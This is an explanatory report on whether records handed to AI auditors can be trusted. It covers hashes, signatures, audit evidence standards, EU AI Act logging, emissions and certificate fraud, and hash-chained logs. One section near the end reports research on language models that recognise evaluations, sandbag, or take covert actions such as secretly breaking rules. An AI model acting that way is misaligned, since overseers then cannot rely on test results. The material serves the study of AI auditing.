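# Integrity and authenticity of records presented to AI auditors

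## What an auditor needs to know about a record

An AI audit is an independent examination of an AI system, or of the organisation that builds or runs it. The auditor checks the organisation's claims against evidence. Such claims might be that the model cannot help anyone build a weapon, or that a person approves every email the agent sends. The auditor can produce some of the evidence directly by questioning the model. Much of the rest consists of records, which are files in which people or software noted what happened during training, testing and use. The audited party, usually the developer or operator, tends to write those records, store them and decide which ones the auditor sees. It also has the most to lose from a bad finding, so the auditor has to ask who wrote a record, and who could have changed it since, before asking what it shows.

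### Who writes, keeps and selects the records

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sorts developers' records by type, from safety policies and organisation charts, through procedures and incident records, to technical material such as evaluation results, system logs and code. Its list of evidence for a thorough audit includes unredacted board minutes, the version history of the training code and snapshots of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The list also includes records of where training data came from and what the filters removed, and the raw logs of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its failures.

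For AI agents, which act through tools such as email or a web browser, the records also include an event log and a transcript. The log is a timestamped list of actions, and the transcript is the full sequence of messages, tool calls and results. The agent harness, the software that runs the agent and calls its tools, usually writes both. Staff write the policies and incident reports. The developer's evaluation software produces the test results, and staff then choose which runs go into the report.

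Sometimes the auditor does not get the underlying record. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models. According to Gomez and colleagues, METR based its assurance mainly on Anthropic's responses to a list of detailed assumptions, and directly inspected little of the sensitive evidence. These responses are also records, but Anthropic wrote them for the auditor.

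### A log with three emails when four went out

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) presents an invented teaching case in which a firm runs an agent that summarises documents and emails them out. The firm hands over the agent's log for March, which has a valid signature and passes its cryptographic checks. The log lists three external emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway, the server that all external mail must pass through, recorded four from the agent's account.

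Integrity means that a record has not changed since someone wrote or sealed it. The agent's log may well have integrity, although Zhao points out that unless an outside party holds an earlier fingerprint of the log, the firm could have rewritten the whole file and signed it again. Authenticity means that the record comes from the stated source and time, so an entry attributed to this agent in March was not written by an engineer in April. Accuracy means that the recorded events happened as described, which the auditor can test by checking, for each of the three entries, that the gateway delivered that attachment to that recipient. Completeness means that the record includes every event it should, and here the log appears to fail. If the agent sent a fourth email, the log is incomplete even if its three entries are true, were signed on the day and have not changed since. Zhao also proves formally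 that signing the audited party's own entries cannot establish that the log is complete.

The agent may have sent the extra email by a route that its harness does not log, someone may have removed the log entry, or an employee may have been using the agent's account. Zhao classes the email as undecidable until another record, such as the gateway's note of which program connected to it, shows who sent it. That seems right, because an auditor can't determine the cause of a mismatch between two records from the mismatch alone.

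### What a hash and a signature establish

A hash is a short, fixed-length value computed from data. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one comma gives a completely different one. With a sound hash function, nobody can in practice construct a second file with the same hash. An auditor who recorded a log's hash in March can recompute it in June to check whether the file has changed, without having kept a copy. In Zhao's case, the mail gateway hashes every attachment it delivers, so the auditor can compare the document that left the firm with the one in the agent's log. The protection depends on who holds the earlier hash. If it is stored on the same server as the file, anyone who can change the file can also replace the hash.

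A digital signature ties a document to a key. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Signing software computes the document's hash and combines it with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature matches the document. A valid signature establishes that someone with the private key signed exactly these bytes, but not that the contents are true. A date inside the document is only the signer's claim about when it was signed. If the firm's engineers hold the key, they can sign an altered log as easily as the original.

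### Where a record can go wrong

An evaluation report can be intact, authentic, complete and accurate about the test, and still mislead a reader about the product if the tested system behaved differently from the one customers use. The model may hold back during tests, which evaluators call sandbagging, or the developer may submit a configuration that customers never use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a more innocent cause, in which the company relaxes a filter, enables a new tool or changes which model answers which request after the test, so the tested configuration no longer matches the product.

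When a record is written, a person or the harness may enter something false or leave out something true. Someone may also edit or delete the file later, not always with bad intent. In one illustrative audit finding from Gomez and colleagues, a company's routine retention schedule purged incident data before the investigation began. In Zhao's case, a storage migration destroys one hour of the log that held the firm's email approvals. No approval for one email survives, but it may have existed, so reporting a violation would be an error. The loss of the log is a separate finding about the firm's record-keeping.

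The auditor may receive a forgery, or a selection of genuine records that makes the company look better than it is. Brundage and colleagues call one version of this problem "portfolio blindness", in which an audit correctly finds that the flagship product is under control but does not examine a riskier internal model with broader permissions.

Hashes and signatures can reveal only changes made after someone computes them. They can expose edits in storage and substitutions at handover, provided that someone outside the audited party holds the hash or has good reason to trust the key. They can't reveal that a model behaved well only for the test, that the harness never logged an email, or that some signed files were left out.

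### How financial auditors rank evidence

Financial auditors have long worked from books kept by the companies they audit, and under their standards they weigh evidence by its source. Two of the main standards are International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 500, from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, and AS 1105, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the audits of companies listed in the United States. Under both, auditors consider whether evidence is relevant to the claim and whether it is reliable, and the two standards largely agree on what makes it reliable. Evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it. Inside evidence is more reliable when the company has effective controls over how it produces and keeps the information. Evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable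 than evidence obtained through someone else, and an original is more reliable than a copy.

An agent log exported by the operator is weak evidence under these rules. It comes from inside the company, the auditor gets it second-hand and as a copy, and the controls around it may themselves be under audit. The gateway log is stronger, but less so than it first appears, because in Zhao's case the firm's own IT department exports it. It is independent of the agent and the team that runs the agent, but it is still an internal record for an auditor who doubts the honesty of the firm as a whole.

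AS 1105 also does not require auditors to be experts in authenticating documents, and the international standards let them treat records as genuine unless they have reason to believe otherwise. That presumption is workable for paper supplier invoices but harder to justify for a log that a short script could regenerate.

Zhao notes that ISA 315, on identifying the risks of misstatement, separates occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (every event was recorded). Auditors test the two in opposite directions. To test occurrence, the auditor starts from an entry in the operator's log and looks for the event outside the log. All three emails would pass this test. To test completeness, the auditor starts from an outside source, here the gateway, and checks whether each event appears in the log. Only this second test would reveal the fourth email, because a sample drawn from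 the log alone cannot include it, however large the sample.

A sound record can still be irrelevant to the claim being audited. In Zhao's case, an agent emails an attachment to a press address on 6 March. Its log holds a confirmation made under a user's account in the agent's chat window. But the firm's policy requires prior approval from a separate authorization server, naming the recipient and the file, and that server holds no such approval. The confirmation may be genuine, but it is evidence only of a click, not of the required approval. If the server's log is complete, this one email contradicts the firm's claim that it followed the policy throughout March. Zhao proposes that the auditor and the operator agree on the terms before anyone opens a file: the policy and its version, the actions and period in question, the records and who writes each, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

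### How far frontier AI audits rely on good faith

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for developers of the most capable models. Audits at higher levels last longer, give auditors access to more of the company's non-public information, and depend less on trusting what the company says.

| Level | Main records and access | What the auditor takes on trust | What can still escape |
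|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited (weeks to a few months) | Queries to several model versions; written statements; limited non-public information | Company statements, largely at face value | Any intentional concealment; gaps between documents and practice |
| AAL-2, moderate (months at least) | Samples of training and testing logs; compute and decision records; staff interviews | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving | Undisclosed training runs; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud |
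| AAL-3, high (several years) | Full access to models; detailed logs with cryptographic proof of origin; authority to examine any decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Compromised monitoring; collusion; compromised hardware supply chains |
| AAL-4, very high (continuous) | Tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure; hardware checks; unannounced inspections | Little beyond well-studied cryptography | Entirely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in the cryptography |

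AAL-2 is a large step up from AAL-1 because auditors rest their conclusions mainly on direct evidence. They rerun a sample of the company's evaluations and check that the model they tested is the one in use, which lets them catch sloppy practice and cherry-picked results. Even so, Brundage and colleagues state that audits at these two levels are less likely to detect fraud than honest error. They recommend these levels for the near term, with AAL-1 as a floor for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. The audits they recommend for now therefore assume that the developer does not deliberately falsify records. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought they could be ready in early and late 2027 respectively if significant investment began soon. They roughly estimate that an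 AAL-1 engagement would cost $300,000–$600,000 and that audits at the top two levels would cost several million dollars a year.

Brundage and colleagues suggest countering selective disclosure with compute accounting, which tracks where a company's computing power went so that an undeclared training run leaves a gap in the totals. They also suggest random sampling of logs, comparison of public with private documents, and protected channels and bounties for whistleblowers. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. Brundage and colleagues attach these measures to the highest assurance levels, but random sampling and document comparison need no new technology, and an AAL-2 audit could use both.

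### Article 12 of the EU AI Act and the draft logging standards

The EU AI Act will make part of this record-keeping a legal duty. *Article 12* requires that high-risk AI systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must capture events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to post-market monitoring, and to monitoring the system's operation. For remote biometric identification, they must at least record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

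These provisions bear on completeness because they determine what a log must be able to contain. The article does not require logs to be tamper-evident or anyone outside the company to hold a copy. Zhao observes that it also does not settle which records would prove a given claim. It covers only high-risk systems, and because that category depends on the use or the product, an agent that sends a firm's emails may fall outside it.

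The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, set new application dates of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III of the AI Act, such as biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Systems on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. One of the regulation's stated reasons for changing the Act is the delay in preparing technical standards.

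Two of the missing standards concern logging. The international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), sets out common capabilities, requirements and an information model for event logs. The European draft is CEN-CENELEC's prEN 18229-1, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international text supplies the technical specification and the European one maps it to the Act, so a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply. In early June, Smith reported that the international text was a final draft and the European one was at enquiry, when national standards bodies comment. According to Zhao, the international text was still a final draft in September and the European one was under approval. A catalogue entry for the European edition of the ISO/IEC draft gives a publication date of 14 June 2027, less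 than six months before the first Article 12 duties begin.

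## Emissions test cheating and falsified product certificates

Some makers of cars, metals and aircraft parts have cheated despite decades of detailed rules about what they must test and record. Volkswagen filed genuine laboratory measurements of cars that polluted far more on the road. Kobe Steel's staff changed the figures on inspection certificates, and people at other companies recorded results for tests they had never run. An auditor who suspects an altered certificate can look for the original measurement and compare the two, but Volkswagen's original measurements were themselves misleading.

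### What Volkswagen left out of its applications

To sell a car in the United States, a manufacturer needs a certificate of conformity from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The manufacturer runs the car through the Federal Test Procedure, a published schedule of speeds, on a dynamometer (a set of rollers in a laboratory) and files the results. The application must also describe every "auxiliary emission control device", meaning any part or software that senses something, such as temperature or speed, and adjusts the emission controls in response. A device that weakens the controls in normal driving without a valid reason, such as protecting the engine from damage, is a defeat device, and the EPA does not certify cars that have one. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) also runs its own approval process.

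In the statement of facts attached to its plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice, Volkswagen admitted cheating on U.S. emissions tests. In 2006 its engineers were designing a diesel engine for the American market. Their supervisors realised that they could not meet the new limit on nitrogen oxides (NOx) with a car that would sell well enough, so the engineers borrowed an idea from software at Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary. That May, one engineer warned colleagues by email that the Audi function served purely to beat the test cycle and was "absolutely not" usable in the American project. Others objected in the autumn. At a meeting in November, a supervisor decided to go ahead and told those present, in substance, not to get caught.

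Volkswagen's applications reported the laboratory test results accurately, but their list of control devices omitted the one that produced those results. The regulators were right to ask for the list, but the only people who could tell them what belonged on it had a reason to lie.

### How the software recognised a test

The test schedule was public, so the engineers knew exactly how the car would be driven during a test. In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues (2017) found that the engine-control software tracked the distance covered against the time since the start and compared this curve with bands drawn around the known test cycles. A car on the test rollers stays within a band because the technician has to follow the schedule, while a car in traffic soon leaves it.

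According to the EPA's September 2015 notice of violation, Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests from the position of the steering wheel, the vehicle's speed, how long the engine had been running, and barometric pressure. When these matched a test, the car ran in a mode that met the NOx limit. Otherwise it switched to a mode in which the emission controls were much less effective, and NOx rose to as much as 35 times the limit, according to the plea agreement. The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* gives a maximum of 40 times the limit.

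In 2012 parts began to fail in customers' Volkswagens. Engineers suspected that some cars were staying in test mode on the road, which put more stress on the exhaust system than it could bear for long. They changed the software to start each car in road mode and switch to test mode only when it recognised a test. They also added a check on the steering angle, since nobody turns the wheel on a dynamometer. A supervisor approved this in April 2013. Volkswagen installed the new function in cars already on the road during routine maintenance, and told owners and regulators that the update improved the vehicle.

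Audi cheated on emissions tests of its larger 3.0-litre engine with software that injected less AdBlue, a mixture of urea and water that breaks down NOx in the exhaust, in ordinary driving than in tests. Using less AdBlue allowed longer intervals between services and a smaller tank, which left more room in the boot. The cheating therefore had an ordinary commercial motive, and an auditor who knew none of the code could have asked how the car met the limit with so little AdBlue.

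### The West Virginia road tests

The gap came to light because the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research organisation, wanted to show European legislators that diesel cars could achieve low NOx, not because anyone was looking for fraud. To prove its point, it chose cars sold under the stricter American limits. This account comes from a timeline by CAFEE (2019), the West Virginia University engine research centre that did the work in the spring of 2013. The centre had proposed a budget of about $194,000 with several options, and slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) record an award of about $69,000.

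Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, drove three diesel cars over five routes in California with a portable instrument that sampled the exhaust. Car A emitted 15 to 35 times the NOx limit and Car B 5 to 20 times. Both had passed dynamometer tests at the California Air Resources Board's laboratory, emitting 0.022 and 0.016 grams per kilometre, about half and just over a third of the limit. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later confirmed that both were Volkswagens.

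The study rules out two innocent explanations. The researchers scanned all three cars for engine faults and found none. They also started the road tests with warm engines, whereas the laboratory cycle includes a cold start, when NOx is normally higher. That difference alone should have made the road figures lower than the laboratory ones.

The results also depended on the route. Car B averaged six times the limit on a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, but stayed below the limit on flat stretches at a steady 120 kilometres an hour. Researchers who had tested it only on those stretches would have found that it met the limit. Car C, from another manufacturer, met the limit on most routes but exceeded it about tenfold on hills. A gap between laboratory and road results is therefore a reason to ask for an explanation, but does not by itself prove that a car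 has a defeat device. Thompson and colleagues limited their conclusions to the three cars they tested.

### Volkswagen's explanations

Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014, and engineers formed a task force to answer the regulators. According to the statement of facts agreed with the U.S. Department of Justice, supervisors decided to conceal the device while appearing to cooperate. In April, the task force gave one of the supervisors a presentation that included the fines the company could face if regulators found the device. In October, Volkswagen employees told CARB that driving patterns and technical issues explained the difference. A voluntary recall followed in December.

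According to the EPA's notice of violation, CARB continued its testing in May 2015, examining recalled cars in the laboratory and on the road, and found that the fix had done little. None of the technical causes Volkswagen had suggested could explain the measurements. The two agencies then threatened to withhold the approval Volkswagen needed to sell its 2016 models.

On 18 August 2015, Volkswagen supervisors approved a script for the next meeting with the California Air Resources Board (CARB) that continued to conceal the defeat device. The next day, an employee departed from the script and told CARB that some cars treated emissions differently on the dynamometer and on the road. Volkswagen formally admitted the defeat device on 3 September. The EPA issued a notice of Clean Air Act violations on 18 September, as CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* announced.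 Meanwhile, about 40 employees at Volkswagen and Audi deleted thousands of documents, many of which the company later recovered.

Regulators still gave a lot of weight to the company's word when they assessed the larger engine. In January 2015, with the smaller engine's emissions still unexplained, CARB refused to approve the 2016 models with the 3.0-litre engine until Audi confirmed that they did not have the same problem. Audi employees gave a presentation on 24 March saying that they did not, and CARB approved the cars the next day. In November the EPA announced that it had found a defeat device in these engines too. Volkswagen denied it the same day, and Audi conceded it 17 days later.

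### Penalties and trials

Volkswagen agreed in January 2017 to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. That March it pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods by means of false statements, and accepted an independent monitor for three years. The plea agreement covers about 585,000 vehicles sold in the United States. The emissions-cheating software was reportedly in 11 million vehicles worldwide, according to the Congressional Research Service. Volkswagen says the affair has cost it about €33 billion, cash.ch's *Gericht kippt Volkswagens Deal mit früherem Audi-Chef* reports.

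German courts are still hearing cases. In May 2025 the regional court in Braunschweig convicted four former managers of fraud and put the damage at about €2.1 billion. The former head of diesel engine development received four and a half years in prison, according to inSüdthüringen's *VW-Abgasskandal*. The defendants have appealed. Rupert Stadler, the former head of Audi, received a suspended sentence in Munich, which became final in December 2025. The Braunschweig court suspended the case against Martin Winterkorn, Volkswagen's chief executive at the time, on health grounds, as The Week's *German court suspends diesel scandal trial of former Volkswagen CEO Winterkorn* (2025) reported. He denies criminal responsibility. A fifth large trial opened on 24 November 2026 against six defendants, with hearings scheduled until December 2028, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *VW-Abgasaffäre* (2026). That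 is more than 15 years after the first cars with the software went on sale.

### Certificates with altered or invented figures

Falsifying a product record usually takes no clever software. A customer who buys aluminium or an engine part receives a certificate stating the test results, and usually has neither the equipment nor the time to repeat the tests. The table lists four cases, with figures from the companies' investigation reports and from prosecutors.

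| Company | What staff falsified | Period | Scale | How it surfaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kobe Steel (Japan) | Inspection data for aluminium, copper and steel products | 1970s to 2017 | More than 600 customers | Internal quality checks |
| Mitsubishi Electric (Japan) | Inspections of train air conditioners, later many other products | About 1985 to 2021 for the air conditioners | 197 cases of misconduct at most of its Japanese plants | Internal inquiry at one plant |
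| Sapa Profiles (United States) | Strength tests of extruded aluminium | 1996 to 2015 | Thousands of certificates, hundreds of customers | Federal investigation, after two failed NASA launches |
| AOG Technics (United Kingdom) | Release certificates for aircraft engine parts | 2019 to 2023 | More than 60,000 parts | A maintenance company asked the supposed issuer |

Kobe Steel staff changed measurements that fell outside the customer's specification so that the certificate showed a pass. They called these shipments *tokusai*, a term Japanese industry normally uses for slightly substandard goods that the customer has knowingly agreed to take, but Kobe Steel's customers did not know. The company's March 2018 report blamed a management that put profit first and paid little attention to what happened in the plants. It also found that plants had accepted orders to specifications they could not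 reliably meet, and that the inspection systems let staff overwrite results. A Japanese court fined the company ¥100 million in 2019.

Mitsubishi Electric's plant in Nagasaki used a computer program to generate plausible inspection figures for air conditioners. The program is a close precedent for a falsified agent log, since its output looks like a long series of separate observations and takes no effort to extend. The outside lawyers who investigated found that staff widely believed the agreed tests were a formality as long as the product worked. The product often did work, and the practice may have lasted for more than three decades because no wave of breakdowns gave anyone a reason to look.

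False records can be hard for an auditor to detect through their consequences. Many of Kobe Steel's customers checked the metal they had received and reported no safety problem. Because products have safety margins, a part can miss its specification slightly without failing, and a record can be false for decades before a problem with the product exposes it.

### Japanese type approval and its test shortcuts

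Japan's transport ministry relies on manufacturers' data for many of the tests a car model must pass to get type approval. After a tip from a whistleblower, Toyota's subsidiary Daihatsu disclosed in April 2023 that it had modified door parts for side-impact tests of cars sold abroad. In December an outside committee reported 174 irregularities, the oldest from 1989, affecting 64 models and three engines. In some crash tests a timer, rather than the car's own sensor, had fired the airbag. In others, staff had tested a seat on one side of the car and entered the result for the other side as well.

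The committee traced the behaviour mainly to development schedules so tight that a failed test would have delayed the launch, and to managers who knew little about the test floor. Daihatsu stopped production at all its Japanese plants, and the ministry revoked approval of three models.

A month later Toyota Industries, which builds diesel engines for Toyota, disclosed a practice much closer to Volkswagen's. It had measured the power of some engines while they ran different control software from the production version, to make the results smoother. The measurements were real, but no customer would drive with that software. Staff swapped the software by hand, so the car did not need a defeat device like Volkswagen's to detect the test.

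The ministry had meanwhile told 85 manufacturers and suppliers to examine their own records. By June 2024, Toyota, Honda, Mazda, Suzuki and Yamaha had reported irregularities covering 38 models. Mazda had altered engine software for power tests, and Honda had entered power figures that differed from the measured ones. Some of Toyota's violations involved a harsher test than the law required, such as hitting the car from behind with a heavier barrier. Toyota argued that these cars were safe, which is plausible, but the record still described a test that had not taken place. The ministry's follow-up inspection found seven more models that Toyota, the largest manufacturer, had not reported.

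### Sapa's aluminium and AOG's engine parts

False certificates sometimes have severe consequences. NASA lost two satellites, the Orbiting Carbon Observatory in February 2009 and Glory in March 2011, because the protective nose cones of their Taurus XL rockets did not come off and the added weight kept the rockets from reaching orbit. A small explosive charge was supposed to break the extruded aluminium joint that held each cone in place. NASA's investigators concluded that the joint had not fractured completely, and traced the metal to Sapa Profiles in Oregon. NASA put the combined loss at more than $700 million.

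Staff at Sapa's laboratory replaced failing strength results with passing ones. They also ran the test machines too fast and cut samples in ways the testing standard did not allow, so some unaltered results were unreliable too. The US Department of Justice said in 2019 that the company wanted to hide the uneven quality of its metal, and that bonuses depended partly on output. Sapa's successor agreed to pay $46 million, and a laboratory supervisor went to prison for three years. NASA relied on the certificates for two launches. Both failed, and the cause of the first failure was not identified in time to prevent the second.

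AOG Technics, a small parts dealer in London, forged the release certificates that accompany aircraft parts. An approved manufacturer or repair shop signs these certificates to state a part's condition and origin. AOG supplied parts for the CFM56, one of the most widely used jet engines, with certificates that the named companies had not signed. In 2023 the maintenance arm of the Portuguese airline TAP thought a supposedly new part looked worn and sent the paperwork to Safran, the French manufacturer named on it. Safran replied that the certificate was not genuine. Airlines then had to take aircraft out of service to find AOG's parts. AOG's director pleaded guilty to fraudulent trading in December 2025, according to the UK's Serious Fraud Office.

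The two frauds call for different checks. Safran could expose AOG's certificate with one reply because it knew what it had issued. If asked the same question, Sapa would have confirmed every false certificate, because it had issued them itself. Digital signatures would have stopped AOG but not Sapa, whose laboratory could have signed its altered results. To detect those alterations, a customer would have needed to retest the metal.

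### The Llama 4 leaderboard entry

AI developers can also submit one product for testing and release another. On 5 April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone can download, and announced a score of 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard that rates models by having users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The score put Maverick in second place. Meta's announcement said the score came from an "experimental chat version", which was a different model from the downloadable one.

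LMArena said within days that Meta should have made clearer that the entry was a customised model, tuned to appeal to human voters. It changed its rules and published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, which showed long, chatty answers full of emojis. The version Meta had released ranked about 32nd when LMArena tested it. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the results were "fudged a little bit", and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

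Meta's substitution is closer to Toyota Industries' engine tests than to Volkswagen's cars. The votes were genuine, but people at Meta chose to submit a version that differed from the downloadable model. Meta also disclosed the substitution, though in wording most readers would have missed, whereas Volkswagen hid its software from regulators for nine years. An auditor could have caught the difference by testing the downloadable model, or by requiring proof that ties a score to the exact weights that produced it.

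*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) describes a less visible problem. The study found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on LMArena before the Llama 4 release, and that the site let some developers publish only the scores they liked. Every score is partly luck, because it depends on which users happened to vote. If all 27 variants were equally good and their errors were independent and normally distributed, the best score would be, on average, about two standard errors above the true value. Publishing only that score would be misleading even if nobody had altered it, because the other 26 would be missing from the record.

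### Models that recognise an evaluation

Volkswagen's engineers had to write code to recognise a test, but language models have acquired a similar ability without anyone programming it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. They scored the answers by the chance that a model rates a random evaluation as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the human comparison group.

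Those models are now more than a year old, and a model that can answer the question when asked may not act on the answer. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, examines whether models do act on it. The researchers trained models to stop taking covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information from the user. The rate for OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4% across their tests, but the models also mentioned more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, the model took fewer covert actions if it believed it was in a test and more if it did not. Part of the measured improvement may therefore have come from the model recognising the test.

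Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from one automated audit. Anthropic took a more direct approach with this model by suppressing its internal patterns associated with recognising a test, and misbehaviour rose somewhat in some of the trials. By February 2026, such awareness had also led an outside tester, Apollo Research, to decline to give a formal assessment of an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's system card, the model showed so much awareness of being tested that Apollo's results would have been weak evidence of its real behaviour.

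Unlike Volkswagen, an AI developer may not know that its product behaves differently under test. Volkswagen engineers designed the switch and supervisors approved it at dated meetings, so an investigator with the emails could reconstruct the decision. A developer whose model behaves better under test may have made no such decision, and the results may mislead it as much as they mislead the auditor. Under a rule like the EPA's, which requires manufacturers to declare every device that changes behaviour, a developer could not declare a tendency it had never noticed. The rule could still require the developer to disclose what it has measured, including how often the model mentions being tested and what happens when researchers suppress that recognition.

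Contag and colleagues identified the few sensor readings that triggered the defeat device, but researchers do not have a full list of the cues that lead a model to treat a scenario as fictional. These may include an implausible company name or a suspiciously tidy task. The direction of the error is also uncertain. The car was always cleaner in the laboratory, whereas a model that takes a scenario for fiction may behave more carefully because it expects to be graded, or less carefully because it thinks nobody can be hurt.

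The fault is also harder to repair in a model than in a car. Volkswagen could remove the defeat device and have its cars retested, but a developer who trains a model to stop mentioning tests may leave its ability to recognize them intact. The next auditor would then receive transcripts with fewer signs of that recognition.

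## Hash chains and Merkle trees

A hash of the whole file can reveal that someone has edited an agent's log. But the log grows with every action, so someone would have to record a new hash each time, and a mismatch would not show which entry had changed. A hash chain ties each entry to everything before it, and a Merkle tree also lets the auditor check one entry without reading the others. Both still require someone outside the company to hold an earlier hash, and the AI logging tools of 2026 mostly leave users to arrange this.

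### A chain of four entries

Suppose an agent's harness writes four log entries one morning. The agent opens a report (m₁), emails it to a journalist (m₂), receives a delivery notice (m₃) and ends the session (m₄). For each entry the harness computes

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ mᵢ)

where H is a hash function such as SHA-256, mᵢ is the text of entry i, and the double bar means joining two pieces of data end to end. The chain starts from a fixed value h₀, such as a row of zeros. The harness hashes h₀ and m₁ to get h₁, then h₁ and m₂ to get h₂, and so on. The last value, h₄, is only 32 bytes long but depends on all four entries.

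Later, someone edits the second entry so that the email appears to have gone to the company's lawyer. Call the edited entry m₂′. An auditor who recomputes the chain from the beginning gets these results:

| Entry | Hash in the log | Recomputed hash | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | h₁ | H(h₀ ‖ m₁) = h₁ | Yes |
| 2 (edited) | h₂ | H(h₁ ‖ m₂′) = h₂′ | No |
| 3 | h₃ | H(h₂′ ‖ m₃) = h₃′ | No |
| 4 | h₄ | H(h₃′ ‖ m₄) = h₄′ | No |

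The first mismatch shows where the edit is. If the editor replaced h₂ in the log with h₂′, the check would fail at entry 3, because the harness computed h₃ from the old h₂. Deleting the second entry, swapping it with the third or inserting a forged one would also cause a mismatch, because some later entry's hash was computed from an entry that no longer directly precedes it.

### Rewriting the log or cutting it short

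If an editor replaces h₂, h₃ and h₄ with recomputed values, the hashes are consistent with the edited entry and every check succeeds. Anyone can do this, because running SHA-256 requires no secret. Only someone who had kept the original h₄ elsewhere could see that the log now ends in a different value.

Cutting the log short is even easier. If someone deletes the last of four entries and its hash, the other three still form a valid chain, so a log that has lost its last hour looks the same as one that stopped an hour earlier. To detect the loss, the auditor needs the last hash or the number of entries from another source. The chain also can't reveal an event that the harness never recorded.

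In *BioFirewall*, Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) describe both weaknesses in their own software, which screens AI agents' plans for editing the human genome and keeps a hash-chained log. In the current release, the same administrator controls the log and the program that verifies it, and so could shorten the log, or rewrite it from any point and recompute the chain. Ali and colleagues therefore state that the chain detects accidental corruption and tampering by people without special privileges, but not a privileged rewrite. The verification program can compare the log with a separately stored final hash and entry count, but whoever installs the software has to find an outside party to store them.

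### Keys that change after every entry

A secret key makes a chain harder to forge. The logging machine can compute a message authentication code (MAC), which works like a hash but needs the key. An intruder who can write to the log but lacks the key can't produce valid codes. BioFirewall offers this as an option. But the machine needs the key for its next entry, so an intruder who takes over the machine usually gets the key too.

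Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, proposed a way to protect at least the entries from before a break-in. They had set out the method in an earlier conference paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*. The logging machine shares a starting key, A₀, with a trusted machine elsewhere. For each entry j, it then does the following:

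1. It encrypts the entry and adds it to a hash chain, which gives the chain value Yⱼ.
2. It computes a MAC of Yⱼ with the current key Aⱼ and stores the result beside the entry.
3. It hashes Aⱼ to get the next key, Aⱼ₊₁.
4. It erases Aⱼ.

The hash runs only one way, so an intruder who breaks in after entry 100 finds the key for entry 101 but can't work back to the key for entry 100. The intruder can delete old entries but can't write replacements with valid codes. The trusted machine has A₀, so it can derive every key and check every code when it next receives the log. When the logging machine closes a log properly, it writes a final entry and erases the last key, so nobody can later shorten the log and give it a new ending.

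Schneier and Kelsey acknowledged that an attacker who takes over a machine can make it log anything from then on, and that cryptography can expose a deletion but not prevent it. A careful attacker might log a fake attack hours after the real one, so that investigators trust the entries written between the two.

Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, found two more gaps. First, an intruder usually wants to start by deleting the latest entries, which may describe the break-in. While the log is still open, the trusted machine has no expected number of entries to compare against, so it can't detect the deletion. The second gap arises when a reviewer reads the log on the compromised machine and has the trusted machine check only the last code. The intruder can edit entries from before the break-in, recompute the hash chain and produce a valid code for the newest entry. The codes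 beside the edited entries are now wrong, but nobody finds out until the trusted machine checks them one by one. Ma and Tsudik proposed combining the signatures of all entries into one and erasing the separate signatures. An intruder then can't remove a single entry's contribution, and must either keep the combined signature whole or start again.

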